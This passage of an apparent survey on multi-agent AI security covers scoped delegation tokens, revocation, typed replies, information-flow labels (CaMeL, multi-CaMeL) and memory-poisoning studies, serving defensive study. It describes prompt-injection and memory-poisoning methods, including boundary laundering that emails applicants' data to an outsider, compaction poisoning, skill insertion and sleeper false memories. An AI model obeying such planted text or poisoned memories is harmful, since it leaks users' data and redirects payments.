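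This construction has practical limits. The calling agent still has its own broader macaroon and must take care not to send that one. A plain macaroon is also a bearer token, so a thief can use it within its restrictions. Any service that checks macaroons needs *K*, which would also let it create unrestricted ones. That is acceptable for a single payment service, but not for services at several companies that do not fully trust one another.

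*AIP* (2026) proposes an Agent Identity Protocol that uses public-key signatures instead, which removes the need to share *K*. It builds on Biscuit, a token format in which each delegation appends a signed block and nobody can alter the earlier blocks. An agent's identity document can also limit the depth of delegation, and the example in *AIP* sets this limit to three. For a single delegation, the protocol uses an ordinary signed token.

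Zhou and Zhang describe AIP as binding delegated authority to individual calls. In general, a token is bound to a call when the token's restrictions include the operation and its arguments, and the receiver checks them against the call before carrying it out. A token for paying invoice 8841 then can't be used to pay invoice 8842.

### A token for one payment

Suppose the employee permits the purchasing agent to make payments of up to 5,000 euros to approved suppliers today. An invoice for 1,150 euros arrives from supplier 417, which is on the approved list. At 10:00 the purchasing agent narrows its macaroon and gives the result to the payment agent:

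sig(1) = HMAC(sig(0), "payments up to 5,000 euros, approved suppliers, today")

sig(2) = HMAC(sig(1), "one payment, up to 1,200 euros, supplier 417, before 10:10")

The payment agent receives both restrictions and sig(2), but not sig(1). It presents the macaroon to the payment service with its request. The payment service would treat the intended request and some altered versions as follows:

| Request | Outcome | Reason |
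|---|---|---|
| 1,150 euros to supplier 417 at 10:04 | Accepted | It meets both restrictions. |
| 1,300 euros to supplier 417 at 10:04 | Refused | It exceeds 1,200 euros, although the employee allowed up to 5,000. |
| 1,150 euros to supplier 602 at 10:04 | Refused | Supplier 602 is approved, but this macaroon covers only supplier 417. |
| 1,150 euros to supplier 417 at 10:12 | Refused | The ten minutes are over, although the employee's permission lasts all day. |
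| 4,000 euros to supplier 417, with the second restriction deleted | Refused | The payment agent cannot produce sig(1), so the signature does not match. |
| 4,000 euros to supplier 417, with a new restriction reading "up to 5,000 euros" | Refused | Every restriction applies, so the limit is still 1,200 euros. |
| A second payment of 600 euros to supplier 417 at 10:06 | Refused if the service keeps records | The signature is still valid, so the service has to remember the first payment. |
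| 1,150 euros to supplier 417, with an attacker's account number | Accepted | Neither restriction mentions the account number. |

If the purchasing agent had named a supplier that was not on the approved list, no payment could have met both restrictions, and the mistake would have cost nothing.

The request with the attacker's account number succeeds because the restriction identifies the supplier only by the label 417. The purchasing agent could add the account number to the restriction, and then neither the payment agent nor a thief could redirect the money. But if the supplier-records agent supplied a false number, the macaroon would restrict payment to that false account.

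Restricting each sub-agent to a subset of the employee's permission also doesn't limit what the sub-agents can spend in total. The purchasing agent could give five sub-agents a macaroon for 1,200 euros each. Each macaroon is narrower than the employee's permission, but together they allow 6,000 euros. If the employee meant 5,000 euros for the whole day, some service has to keep a running total. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on such combined effects among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that tracks budgets and past actions, but its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time, which is harder to arrange when sub-agents work in parallel.

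### Asking for more authority

Sometimes a task legitimately needs more than the token allows. If the invoice turns out to be for 1,350 euros, the purchasing agent can issue a new macaroon, because its own limit is higher. An invoice for 6,200 euros has to go back to a person.

A2A has an "authorization required" task state for this, and AGNTCY traces how a request moves up the chain. The payment agent pauses its task and describes what it needs. The purchasing agent, as its client, is responsible for obtaining the authorization. If it cannot grant the request itself, it moves its own task into the same state, and the employee or a manager sees the request. In a longer chain, each agent pauses in turn until the request reaches someone who can decide.

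A2A does not define what that person's answer means. A manager who approves the 6,200 euros might intend to allow this payment, any payment to this supplier, or a higher limit for the rest of the day. The protocol leaves the scope, duration and revocation of the approval to the agent's developers, the credential's issuer or an extension. However, its working draft forbids an agent from treating the change of state as permission in itself, or from assuming that a credential obtained this way covers later messages in the same task.

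AGNTCY has sketched a token that would tie an approval to one task, one action and one resource, but it does not yet issue such tokens. Its existing service can pause a call and send a notification to a person's device showing the caller, the agent or tool being called, and the action. AGNTCY proposes combining this with A2A's paused tasks so the person also sees the original objective. That would help a manager notice that a 6,200-euro transfer has little to do with the packaging order.

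Kasselman and colleagues require the authorization server to turn a user's confirmation into a verifiable grant, so clicking "approve" in a chat window is not enough. They suggest one protocol that can send the user an approval request by phone, but concede that it does not suit confirmations in the middle of a task. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents would generate.

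An agent's authority can also grow through repeated user approvals. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that a client asking for more authority during a task should preserve the scopes it requested earlier. After several approvals, an agent may hold a much broader token than it started with. Attenuation does not prevent this because it limits what agents hand down, not what a user grants them.

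### Revocation when callers share a sub-agent

A company may need to withdraw authority early, for example after someone compromises the purchasing agent. Revoking the original token may not be enough. Jones explains that under token exchange, revocation does not generally extend to tokens that agents have already obtained with the original. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services subscribe to security notifications and, when one arrives, stop using the affected tokens and cached decisions. If a notification gets lost, the ten-minute limit on the payment agent's macaroon still applies.

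It is harder to decide who should lose authority when several agents share a sub-agent. Suppose an expenses agent, which reimburses employees for travel, also uses the payment agent. Withdrawing the purchasing agent's delegation should not stop the reimbursements. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent delegations as a graph *G*, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it authorises. Let reach(*G*) be the set of agents that can be reached by following arrows from a trusted starting point, such as the company. When the company removes an arrow *e*, the agents that should lose authority are

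*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

The backslash means "without", so the formula gives the agents that had authority before the removal and have none after it. If *e* runs from the purchasing agent to the payment agent, the set is empty, because the company can still reach the payment agent through the expenses agent. The payment agent loses only its authority to act for the purchasing agent.

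Simpler rules can revoke too many agents or too few. Revoking the payment agent and everything below it would stop the travel reimbursements. Revoking only agents in the company's own register would miss a partner's sub-agent that had no other source of authority. If the company withdraws both callers' delegations at once and its software calculates the effect of each separately, it will count the other caller as valid each time and leave the payment agent active with no valid caller.

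Liu and colleagues tested their rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and ran each combination 20 times. Thirteen of the 25 included an agent with more than one caller, and eight included sharing across organisations. The rule preserved a shared agent's authority in all 320 cases where the agent still had another valid caller but would have been cut off by the simpler rule of revoking everything below. These results confirm that the software follows the definition, but they do not measure how often agents share sub-agents in practice.

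The rule assumes that one valid path is enough to authorise an agent. A company that requires two approvals for large payments would need a different formula. Liu and colleagues also leave open how revocations reach the services that must enforce them, so a service that has not received a revocation will continue to accept the old delegation.

### Can anyone write the right scope?

All these mechanisms enforce limits that a program can check, such as 1,200 euros and supplier 417. But the employee may have written only "please pay the packaging invoice". A person or model must translate that sentence into limits, and the standards offer little help. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to do it, but treat the method as out of scope for their draft. AGNTCY points out that an A2A request has no standard field for the skill the caller wants, so the receiving agent infers it from the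 prose. Ibrahim and Li add that agents can come up with actions that nobody listed when writing the scopes.

The best reply is that the translation does not have to be perfect. Zhou and Zhang observe that a model may choose the scope, and cryptographic attenuation then prevents later delegations from expanding it. If the purchasing agent's model picks the wrong supplier, the employee's outer limit still applies. This limits the damage but does not prevent the error, because the agent could still pay 4,999 euros to the wrong approved supplier. The outer limit therefore matters most, and a person or a fixed company policy can set it before any model reads an invoice.

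Developers can also reduce how much the model has to translate. For a routine payment, ordinary code can copy the amount and supplier number from the invoice record into the token. Ibrahim and Li suggest limiting the resources an agent can reach instead of listing every action, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. Zhou and Zhang describe Conseca, a system that derives its restrictions only from context designated as trusted, so hostile text has less opportunity to influence them. None of this works well for open-ended tasks, where a narrow scope may block a step the agent needs and a wide one lets an attacker do more.

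A service at the end of a long chain often cannot verify how the authority reached it. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that no deployed standard verifies a chain of several. Two newer proposals, both individual drafts, are meant to address this gap. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write that token exchange lacks common rules for preserving and validating the path, and they define six ways to record it. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) finds no consistent way to represent delegated actors across the existing kinds of token.

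Under the existing standards, a service within one company can reasonably rely on its own authorization server alone, which checked the latest exchange, because the same server can oversee every exchange and transaction tokens can keep the payment details fixed. Between companies, each server can check only part of the chain, and the last service depends on all the servers before it. Signed chains like AIP's would let that service check the earlier steps itself, provided every company adopted the same format. Until then, a company can keep the authority to make payments within its own systems and use partners' agents only to obtain information.

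## How is what the caller receives restricted?

An agent that only supplies information can still do damage through its reply. The supplier-records agent might give the purchasing agent a fact that the employee has no right to know, such as a discount another department negotiated. It might also repeat a sentence from a supplier's website that the purchasing agent's model then follows as an instruction. Preventing the leak protects confidentiality, and keeping hostile text away from the caller's model protects integrity. A check for secrets can miss an injection because it came from a public website, and a check for injections can miss the discount because it is harmless to the model that reads it.

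### Filtering by caller and by user

In A2A, as AGNTCY explains, a request to list tasks returns only those the caller may access. When a caller asks for a particular task, or tries to cancel it or follow its progress, the server must check access before it runs any query that could reveal whether the task exists. Otherwise a caller could try different task identifiers and tell which are real by whether the server returns "forbidden" or "not found". A2A leaves each agent's developers to set the boundaries between callers.

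The content of an answer needs its own filter, because a sub-agent that serves many callers usually has wider access than any one of them. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of records that *x* may read. The supplier-records agent should answer only from

*R*(employee) ∩ *R*(purchasing agent) ∩ *R*(supplier-records agent)

If the access token names both the employee and the agent, the database can apply this rule itself and return only the permitted records, so the supplier-records agent's model never reads the others.

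In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind, in which a sub-agent could read a private table only if the person using the system had the right to read it. For anyone else, the sub-agent could not even learn that the table existed, so no question could extract the data. But when the agents worked for someone who had that right, hostile text in the public data could still make them send private records to an outsider. Four of the five models tested were vulnerable to at least one such attack. The filter had worked correctly, since that person was allowed to read the records, but it did not control where the records went next.

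A weaker design lets the sub-agent's model read everything and write free prose, relying on instructions to stop it from revealing confidential data. Asked about prices, the model might reply that it cannot discuss the other department's contract, but that the employee's own terms are less favourable. A filter that searches for confidential numbers would miss this leak because the reply contains none.

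Developers also tend to check messages between agents less carefully than answers to people. *AgentLeak* (2026) reports that these messages often contain the full task context, including sensitive details that a filter would remove from the user's answer. The frameworks it examined had no comparable protection for messages between agents.

### Sending less in both directions

Minimisation means sending another agent only what the task requires. An agent cannot pass on or store in its memory what it never receives. The purchasing agent can give the supplier-records agent a supplier number without the invoice, the employee's name or the department's budget. In return, the purchasing agent needs an account number and a due date, not the supplier's whole file.

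In *AirGapAgent*, an early design by Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), a separate language model decides what data each task requires. Suppose a user asks a personal assistant to book a restaurant table. Before the assistant contacts the restaurant, the separate model reads the task and the user's profile and selects the items that are appropriate to share, such as a name and phone number. The assistant talks to the restaurant with only those items. The restaurant can invent an emergency to justify a question about the user's health, but the assistant does not have that information, and the question does not reach the model that selected the data. If the task does need more data, the assistant has to ask the user.

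The researchers tested this with invented user profiles. An ordinary assistant running on Google's Gemini Ultra model protected 94 percent of the private data from plain questions, but only 45 percent when the question included a false story that changed the apparent context. With the separate model, 97 percent was protected under the same attack. Each attacker could ask only one question, so the tests did not cover an outside agent that collects details gradually over a long conversation.

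AirGapAgent either shares an item or withholds it, which works poorly when a task needs a rough version. A travel agent may need to know that a customer is an adult with a food allergy, but not the customer's date of birth or medication. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a data abstraction firewall, which makes the data less precise before the assistant sees them. For example, a home address becomes "departing from the Paris area". The firewall receives the stored data and a set of rules for the type of task, but none of the outside agent's messages, so the outside agent cannot influence it. A language model wrote the rules after reading examples of ordinary and hostile conversations.

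Abdelnabi and colleagues compared their system with their own adaptation of AirGapAgent, using GPT-5 on travel bookings. Attempts to extract private data succeeded 67.3 percent of the time against the adaptation and 5.5 percent against their system. This difference overstates the benefit of data abstraction, because their system also had a second firewall for incoming messages. In a related test with more user profiles, 29.3 percent of attacks succeeded against data abstraction alone. That still suggests a clear but smaller benefit over an all-or-nothing choice.

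### Typed replies

The firewall for incoming messages replaces prose with a form. A language model reads the outside agent's message and fills in fixed fields, such as a price, a range of dates, or a room type chosen from "standard", "deluxe" and "suite". An ordinary program then checks every field and removes anything the form does not allow. It also replaces names, which could contain any text, with identifiers such as "hotel_3", and restores the names when the assistant writes back. Because the form has no field for general remarks, the program will remove an instruction written in prose even if hostile text misleads the model that fills in the form.

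The supplier-records agent could reply in the same way, with an account number, a due date and a status that must be "approved", "pending", "blocked", "closed" or "unknown". Suppose it has read a supplier's website where an attacker planted a false account number and an instruction to pay all outstanding invoices today. The instruction fits none of the three fields, so it never reaches the purchasing agent's model, but the false account number does fit. European account numbers include check digits, which would catch a typing error but not a valid number for the attacker's own account.

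In tests on travel, real estate and insurance, the two firewalls together reduced the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 84.7 to 10.2 percent. They reduced the success rate of security attacks, in which the outside agent tries to change the assistant's plans or misuse its tools, from 60.4 to 3.4 percent. Most of the security gain came from the form. On travel bookings, the form without data abstraction reduced the success rate of security attacks from 55.3 to 1.1 percent. It also reduced the success rate of privacy attacks from 88.5 to 20.7 percent, because the form has no field for persuasive requests for personal details either.

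The assistants generally completed their tasks about as well as before, and some did better. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage of the required steps fell from 90.5 to 86.7 percent in the travel privacy tests. Abdelnabi and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge the results against written criteria.

In about three-quarters of the security attacks that still succeeded, mostly in insurance, the outside agent offered a valid product that the user had not asked for. A self-serving offer can fit the form as well as a suitable one. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that invented prices and ratings will also pass if they have the right format. They add that the form may even make a false offer harder to doubt, because it removes the pushy language that might have made the assistant suspicious. They suggest comparing important values with a trusted source. The purchasing agent could do this by looking up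 the account number in the accounting database before every payment.

A program that restricts the format of a reply must also check that the source has the authority to make the decision. Zhou and Zhang imagine a program that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". A "yes" from a source without that authority could send a confidential document out of the company.

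Forms work best when developers can predict the answers. A due date fits in a date field, but when the caller asks for an explanation of an unusual contract clause, more of the reply has to be free text. Replacing that text with identifiers would remove the explanation the caller wanted.

### Labels that follow the data

A form checks one reply at one boundary, and the account number may then pass through several more agents. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and gives labels to everything derived from them. Each item has a secrecy label and a trust label. For an output made from *n* inputs, the rule is

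secrecy(output) = max{secrecy(input 1), …, secrecy(input *n*)}

trust(output) = min{trust(input 1), …, trust(input *n*)}

The program releases the output to a receiver only if

secrecy(output) ≤ clearance(receiver)

A tool can also require a minimum level of trust for its inputs. *SPA* (2026) traces these ideas to two classic computer security models, Bell–LaPadula for secrecy and Biba for trust. The receiver can be a channel as well as an agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a public chat and a company's authenticated chat different labels, so the program can allow a transfer to one and block the same transfer to the other.

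Suppose the company has three secrecy levels (public, internal and confidential) and two trust levels (untrusted and trusted). The purchasing agent has internal clearance, and the payment tool accepts only a trusted account number. The supplier-records agent has three possible sources for its reply:

| Source | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting database | Internal | Trusted |
| Memo about another department's discount | Confidential | Trusted |
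| Supplier's website | Public | Untrusted |

If the supplier-records agent's model reads all three, its reply is confidential and untrusted, and the program blocks it. If the agent starts again in a fresh context without the memo, the reply is internal and untrusted. The purchasing agent may receive it, but the payment tool will reject an account number taken from it. A reply based only on the database is internal and trusted, so the payment can go ahead. This is true even if the number in the database is wrong, because the trust label describes where the number came from, not whether it is correct.

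The reply based on all three sources is confidential even if it mentions only a due date that also appears in the database. The program cannot determine which source influenced a sentence, so it has to treat each sentence as influenced by all of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls it an open challenge to choose which parts of a context to label separately. Labelling each message separately is one practical option, but a single message can combine several sources.

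### FIDES and CaMeL

Two systems from 2025 apply these ideas to language models. FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, keeps a secrecy label and a trust label for the planning model's current context and blocks any tool call that would break the tool's policy. Ordinary trusted code around each tool labels the results. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that the labels would soon become too restrictive if every result went straight into the context. To avoid this, FIDES can hide untrusted content from the planning model.

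CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, makes a stricter separation. Its planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no tool results. It writes a short Python program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. When the program needs to summarise a document or extract a value, it calls another model that has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values came from which sources, and checks the company's policies before each tool call. Hostile text on a website cannot add a step to the program, but it can corrupt a value. This can change which of the planned steps run, for example if the program pays only when the supplier's status is "approved".

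The planning model has to write this program before it sees any data, which makes some tasks fail. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, where an orchestrator delegates to four sub-agents. Adding CaMeL to every agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

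Many failures occurred because a tool result showed that the task needed a step the program lacked. In others, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The calling agent's program did not detect the substitution and continued. No attacker was involved, and the same could happen if the supplier-records agent returned the account of a supplier with a similar name.

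### Carrying labels from one agent to another

Running CaMeL on every agent does not fully secure the calls between them. The calling agent's program can insert text from an untrusted source into a sub-agent's task description. The sub-agent treats its caller as its user, so its planning model treats that text as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

In one demonstration, an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent all ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A hostile line in the database never reached the planning models of the orchestrator or the database agent, and both agents followed their normal programs. But the orchestrator put the summary in its instruction to the notification agent, whose planning model then added a step that emailed the applicants' details to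 an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the gap exists beyond this arrangement. An agent that uses a tool returning untrusted text can copy that text into the instructions of a sub-agent, if it has one. If it has only a caller, it can return the text to the caller, which can copy it into a later instruction to the same agent. Two agents and one untrusted tool are therefore enough to create the gap. The proof assumes that users can ask for tasks that pass results along in this way, but does not show how often they do.

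The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides every call to a sub-agent into a message and a set of named values. The message contains the instructions, which the sub-agent's planning model can read. Anything that came from a tool must go in the named values, which the planning model can use in its program but cannot read. The interpreter enforces this division and keeps each value's record of origin attached as the value moves between agents. The purchasing agent could tell the payment agent to "pay the supplier using the supplied account number" without the number appearing in the payment agent's instructions.

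To test it, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the tools of an existing prompt injection benchmark among several sub-agents. They ran 949 attacks per model in each of three configurations, with these success rates:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
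| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even when unprotected, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that it might not resist attackers who adapt their methods to it. CaMeL on each agent had already stopped nearly every attack, including the one that Naik and colleagues devised, which failed in all five trials. The best argument for multi-CaMeL is that it closes, by construction, a known gap used by every attack that got past individual CaMeL. The additional protection lowered task success on the maintenance tasks by an average of 3.2 percentage points, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

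The guarantee depends on the interpreter tracking every dependency, and CaMeL's interpreter can miss some. For example, if a program changes a setting only when a website contains a certain word, an unchanged setting reveals that the word is absent, but the interpreter may still label the setting trusted. Multi-CaMeL inherits this weakness. The experiments ran without secrecy policies, so they measured resistance to hostile instructions, not how well labels prevent leaks. The design covers agents arranged in a tree, where each sub-agent has one caller. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory and direct exchanges between peer agents to future work.

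A false account number would pass through multi-CaMeL as a named value without any planning model reading it. To stop the payment, the company would also need a policy that accepts account numbers only from a trusted source.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) takes a less restrictive approach to sub-agents that read untrusted text. It uses labels to limit which tools they can call after reading it, rather than taking away all their tools. For example, a sub-agent that has visited a supplier's website might still be able to search a public company register but not change the supplier's stored account number. The agent that called it can continue without being exposed to the website's text.

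### Who may lower a label?

Under the basic rule, combining data can raise secrecy and lower trust, but never the reverse. Over time, more data become too secret to release or too untrusted to act on, a problem known as label creep. Label creep is worse for agents that keep a memory. If the purchasing agent reads and stores one confidential memo, everything it writes afterwards may be confidential, even a routine order for paper.

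Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how the arrangement of agents affects this problem, without using language models. They generated 1,000 random tasks of twenty tool calls each and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent that handled sensitive data, even just to relay it, kept the high label for the rest of the task. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under the high label, since a policy might block those calls.

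Systems in which every message passed through an orchestrator did worst, because the orchestrator relays data between the other agents and collects their labels. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, their share of affected calls was about five percentage points higher than in an ideal layout where agents exchange data directly. Connecting every agent to every other avoids this, but *n* agents then need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections (10 for five agents, 190 for twenty), and someone has to monitor them all. Assigning the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the problem in every layout. For example, the company could have a separate agent handle confidential contracts, so that the supplier-records agent could still answer ordinary questions.

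The simulation used random tasks and a very cautious rule, so its ranking of layouts is more useful than its exact percentages. Even the ideal layout left many calls under the high label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design cannot replace a way to lower labels.

Declassification lowers a secrecy label so that data can be released, and endorsement allows less trusted data to influence a protected decision. An agent's model should not be able to do either on its own, because text that could cause it to leak a secret could also cause it to relabel the secret first. An authorized person should decide, or fixed code should apply a rule that such a person approved.

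Typed replies limit how much a declassified answer can reveal. An answer with *k* possible values reveals at most log₂ *k* bits of information, which is about 2.3 bits for one of five options and 8.5 bits for a date within a year. The company could let fixed code read a confidential contract and release only the due date. Repeated questions can defeat such a limit. If a secret discount is a whole number from 0 to 31 percent, a caller can find it with five yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time. The program must therefore track what each caller has already learned. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much an output reveals about its sources, instead of marking it as secret or not.

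Endorsing the supplier's account number requires evidence from outside the reply, because a correct format doesn't show who owns the account. An employee could call the supplier on a number the company already had, and the program could then mark the account number as trusted. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Prudentia that separates permission to trust data from approval to perform an action, so confirming the account number would not also approve a payment to it.

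## How does an agent's memory become poisoned?

The payment tool can reject an untrusted account number only while the program still has a record of where the number came from, and that record is often lost when an agent saves information to memory. The supplier-records agent might read a false account number on a website on Monday and save it as an ordinary sentence. On Friday, a search returns the sentence alongside entries from the accounting database, with nothing to show that it came from a website. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that current agents have no robust way to track the origin of what they store. This helps the attacker, who needs only one successful write to poison memory, whereas a prompt injection has to be in the context each time it takes effect.

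### The life of a memory entry

Lin and colleagues divide the life of a memory entry into six phases: writing, storage, retrieval, use, sharing with other agents, and removal. False content usually enters during writing.

Storage can then strengthen a false entry. Memory systems index, merge and compress their entries, and a false statement about one payment may become a general lesson that appears more authoritative and that searches return more often. Lin and colleagues describe ShadowMerge, an attack on memory that stores facts as a graph. The attack uses ordinary conversations to introduce a relation that conflicts with existing ones. When the system merges entries, it places the conflicting relations close together, so a search is more likely to return them together. A system that keeps recently used entries and deletes the rest may also preserve a false entry and lose the correct one.

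A false entry has no effect until a search returns it, but it can then strongly influence the agent. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which a prominent memory overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent called, in what order and with what arguments.

An attack therefore has to get through three steps:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

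If an agent saves 80 percent of an attacker's false entries, retrieves half of those when they matter, and acts on half of the ones it retrieves, the attack succeeds 20 percent of the time. Many published success rates measure only one of these steps, which partly explains why they range from a few percent to almost 100 percent.

### Four routes into memory

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. In an explicit write, the agent follows an instruction in text it reads to remember something, and stores it as given. Many agents have a standing policy in their system prompt, such as an instruction to save useful information, and the model judges what qualifies. In compaction, the program has the model summarise the history into memory when the context is nearly full or the session is ending. Some agents can turn a completed task into a skill,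 a saved procedure that they follow for similar tasks. A poisoned skill can do more damage than a false fact because it directly controls what the agent does.

Nine weaknesses make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data and can lose track of which source a statement came from. Two more are in developers' prompts, which often define vaguely what to save. Their instructions for summarising also rarely distinguish trusted sources from untrusted ones.

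The other five come from the system around the model:

- Nothing checks an entry between the model's decision to save it and the write itself.
- Text from every source shares one context, so any source can influence what the agent saves.
- An attacker can adjust the length of a document so that compaction starts while the hostile text is still in the context.
- Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent saves it.
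- An agent that revises its own skills treats every step that ran without an error as validated, so a hostile step can become more firmly embedded with each revision.

### Six attacks on two agents

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, to measure how often such attacks work. The attacker can place text in web pages, documents, emails and tool results, but cannot read the memory, change the system prompt or pose as the user. In each case, the agent carries out an ordinary task that involves the attacker's text, and a language model then checks whether the false content is in the agent's memory. If it is, the researchers start a new session with a related request and check whether the agent's response reflects it.

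The tests used two open-source agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, with the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B. The "acted on" rates below are calculated only from cases in which the agent had already saved the false content.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: acted on | HERMES: saved | HERMES: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
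| Conditional command | An instruction that takes effect when the user gives a common reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Compaction poisoning | A claim repeated until the summary includes it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact | An ordinary-looking statement with no instruction | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False precedent | An invented record of a successful past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
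| Skill insertion | A hostile step in a task that becomes a skill | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for HERMES. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how readily each agent writes and reads memory. HERMES is more permissive about what it saves and compacts its memory once it reaches only 2,200 characters. It also puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a false entry is present even when it is irrelevant. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

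The researchers conclude that agents which write and retrieve memories more freely, to do better on long tasks, are easier to poison. The explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two agents on one model is weak evidence for a general rule, because the agents also differ in other ways. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers also simplified the tests by giving the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted data, so the rates may differ in real use.

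### Why prompt injection filters miss false memories

Memory poisoning and prompt injection both arrive in the text an agent reads, but filters for prompt injection don't reliably stop memory poisoning. Dash and colleagues tested four such defences. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model as a guard. It caught 67.7 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless texts. PIGuard caught 38.3 percent, and CommandSans caught 52.3 percent but also flagged 45 percent of the harmless texts.

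The filters did much worse when the text contained no recognisable command. For example, a sentence that gives a supplier's bank account looks the same to a filter whether the number is right or wrong. PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 84.4 percent for attacks with explicit signs to 42.5 percent for those without. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning did not help, and retraining PIGuard raised its overall detection rate only to 47.7 percent.

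Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases in *MemPoison* and found that these filters can still prevent a good deal of harm. Without a defence, poisoned memory moved the agent's answer to the attacker's target in 62.6 percent of cases. With PromptGuard, a classifier trained to detect prompt attacks, it did so in 27.7 percent. Dash and colleagues measured whether a filter flags hostile text, while Gao and colleagues measured the agent's final answer, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Both studies nevertheless indicate that injection filters give partial protection.

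PromptGuard worked best against a single, openly harmful entry, where it cut the attack success rate from 45.4 to 12.6 percent. It was less effective when the attacker split the false content among several entries, letting 30.4 percent of these attacks through. For example, one note might say that a supplier has two bank accounts, another that the newer account is faster, and a third might give its number. Each note seems harmless, but together they redirect the payment. PromptGuard also let through 35.1 percent of attacks in which an entry stays inactive until a particular situation, such as the end-of-month report.

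To confirm that the stored entries caused the wrong answers, Gao and colleagues removed those entries from what the agent had retrieved and reran the same request. Between 89 and 96 percent of the poisoned answers became correct, depending on the type of attack.

### False memories that act in later conversations

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls sleeper memory poisoning. A user gives an assistant a document that an attacker has altered, and the assistant saves a false memory about the user, such as a wish to have all exported files sent to a certain address. The memory may have no effect for weeks, until the user asks for an export.

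The researchers searched for an attack that would work with many documents and many false memories. One language model proposed a text, a second explained its failures, and the first revised it. The researchers could also reword a false memory to resemble questions the user was likely to ask later, making it more likely to be retrieved. They tested the resulting attack on 700 combinations of a document and a false memory, 500 aimed at changing what the assistant says and 200 at changing what it does with its tools.

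When the assistant's own model decided what to save, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 percent of the false memories about conversation and 91.5 percent of those about actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2 and 6.5 percent, respectively. The rates were lower for every model when a separate program managed the memory. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it in the style of Claude or Gemini.

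In later sessions, agents retrieved false memories about actions in 94 to 98 percent of cases when the user's request was related to them, but in only 13 to 18 percent when it was not. When the request was related, agents acted on the memories they retrieved in anywhere from 60 percent of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 89 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ICML 2026 listing of *Hidden in Memory* gives this range as a share of successful injections, but Pulipaka and colleagues calculated it as a share of retrieved memories.

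Across all three steps, the attack on actions succeeded in 3 to 66 percent of cases with related requests, depending on the model, and in at most 5 percent with unrelated ones. False memories worked best when they looked like useful background, because the agent could then follow them while still appearing to do what the user had asked.

The researchers also repeated 25 successful attacks by hand on each of three public chat services. The false memory took hold 24 times each with ChatGPT and Claude, and 22 times with Kimi. This confirms that the attacks can carry over to real products, but it doesn't measure how often an average attack would work there, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded.

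### How the memory system changes the outcome

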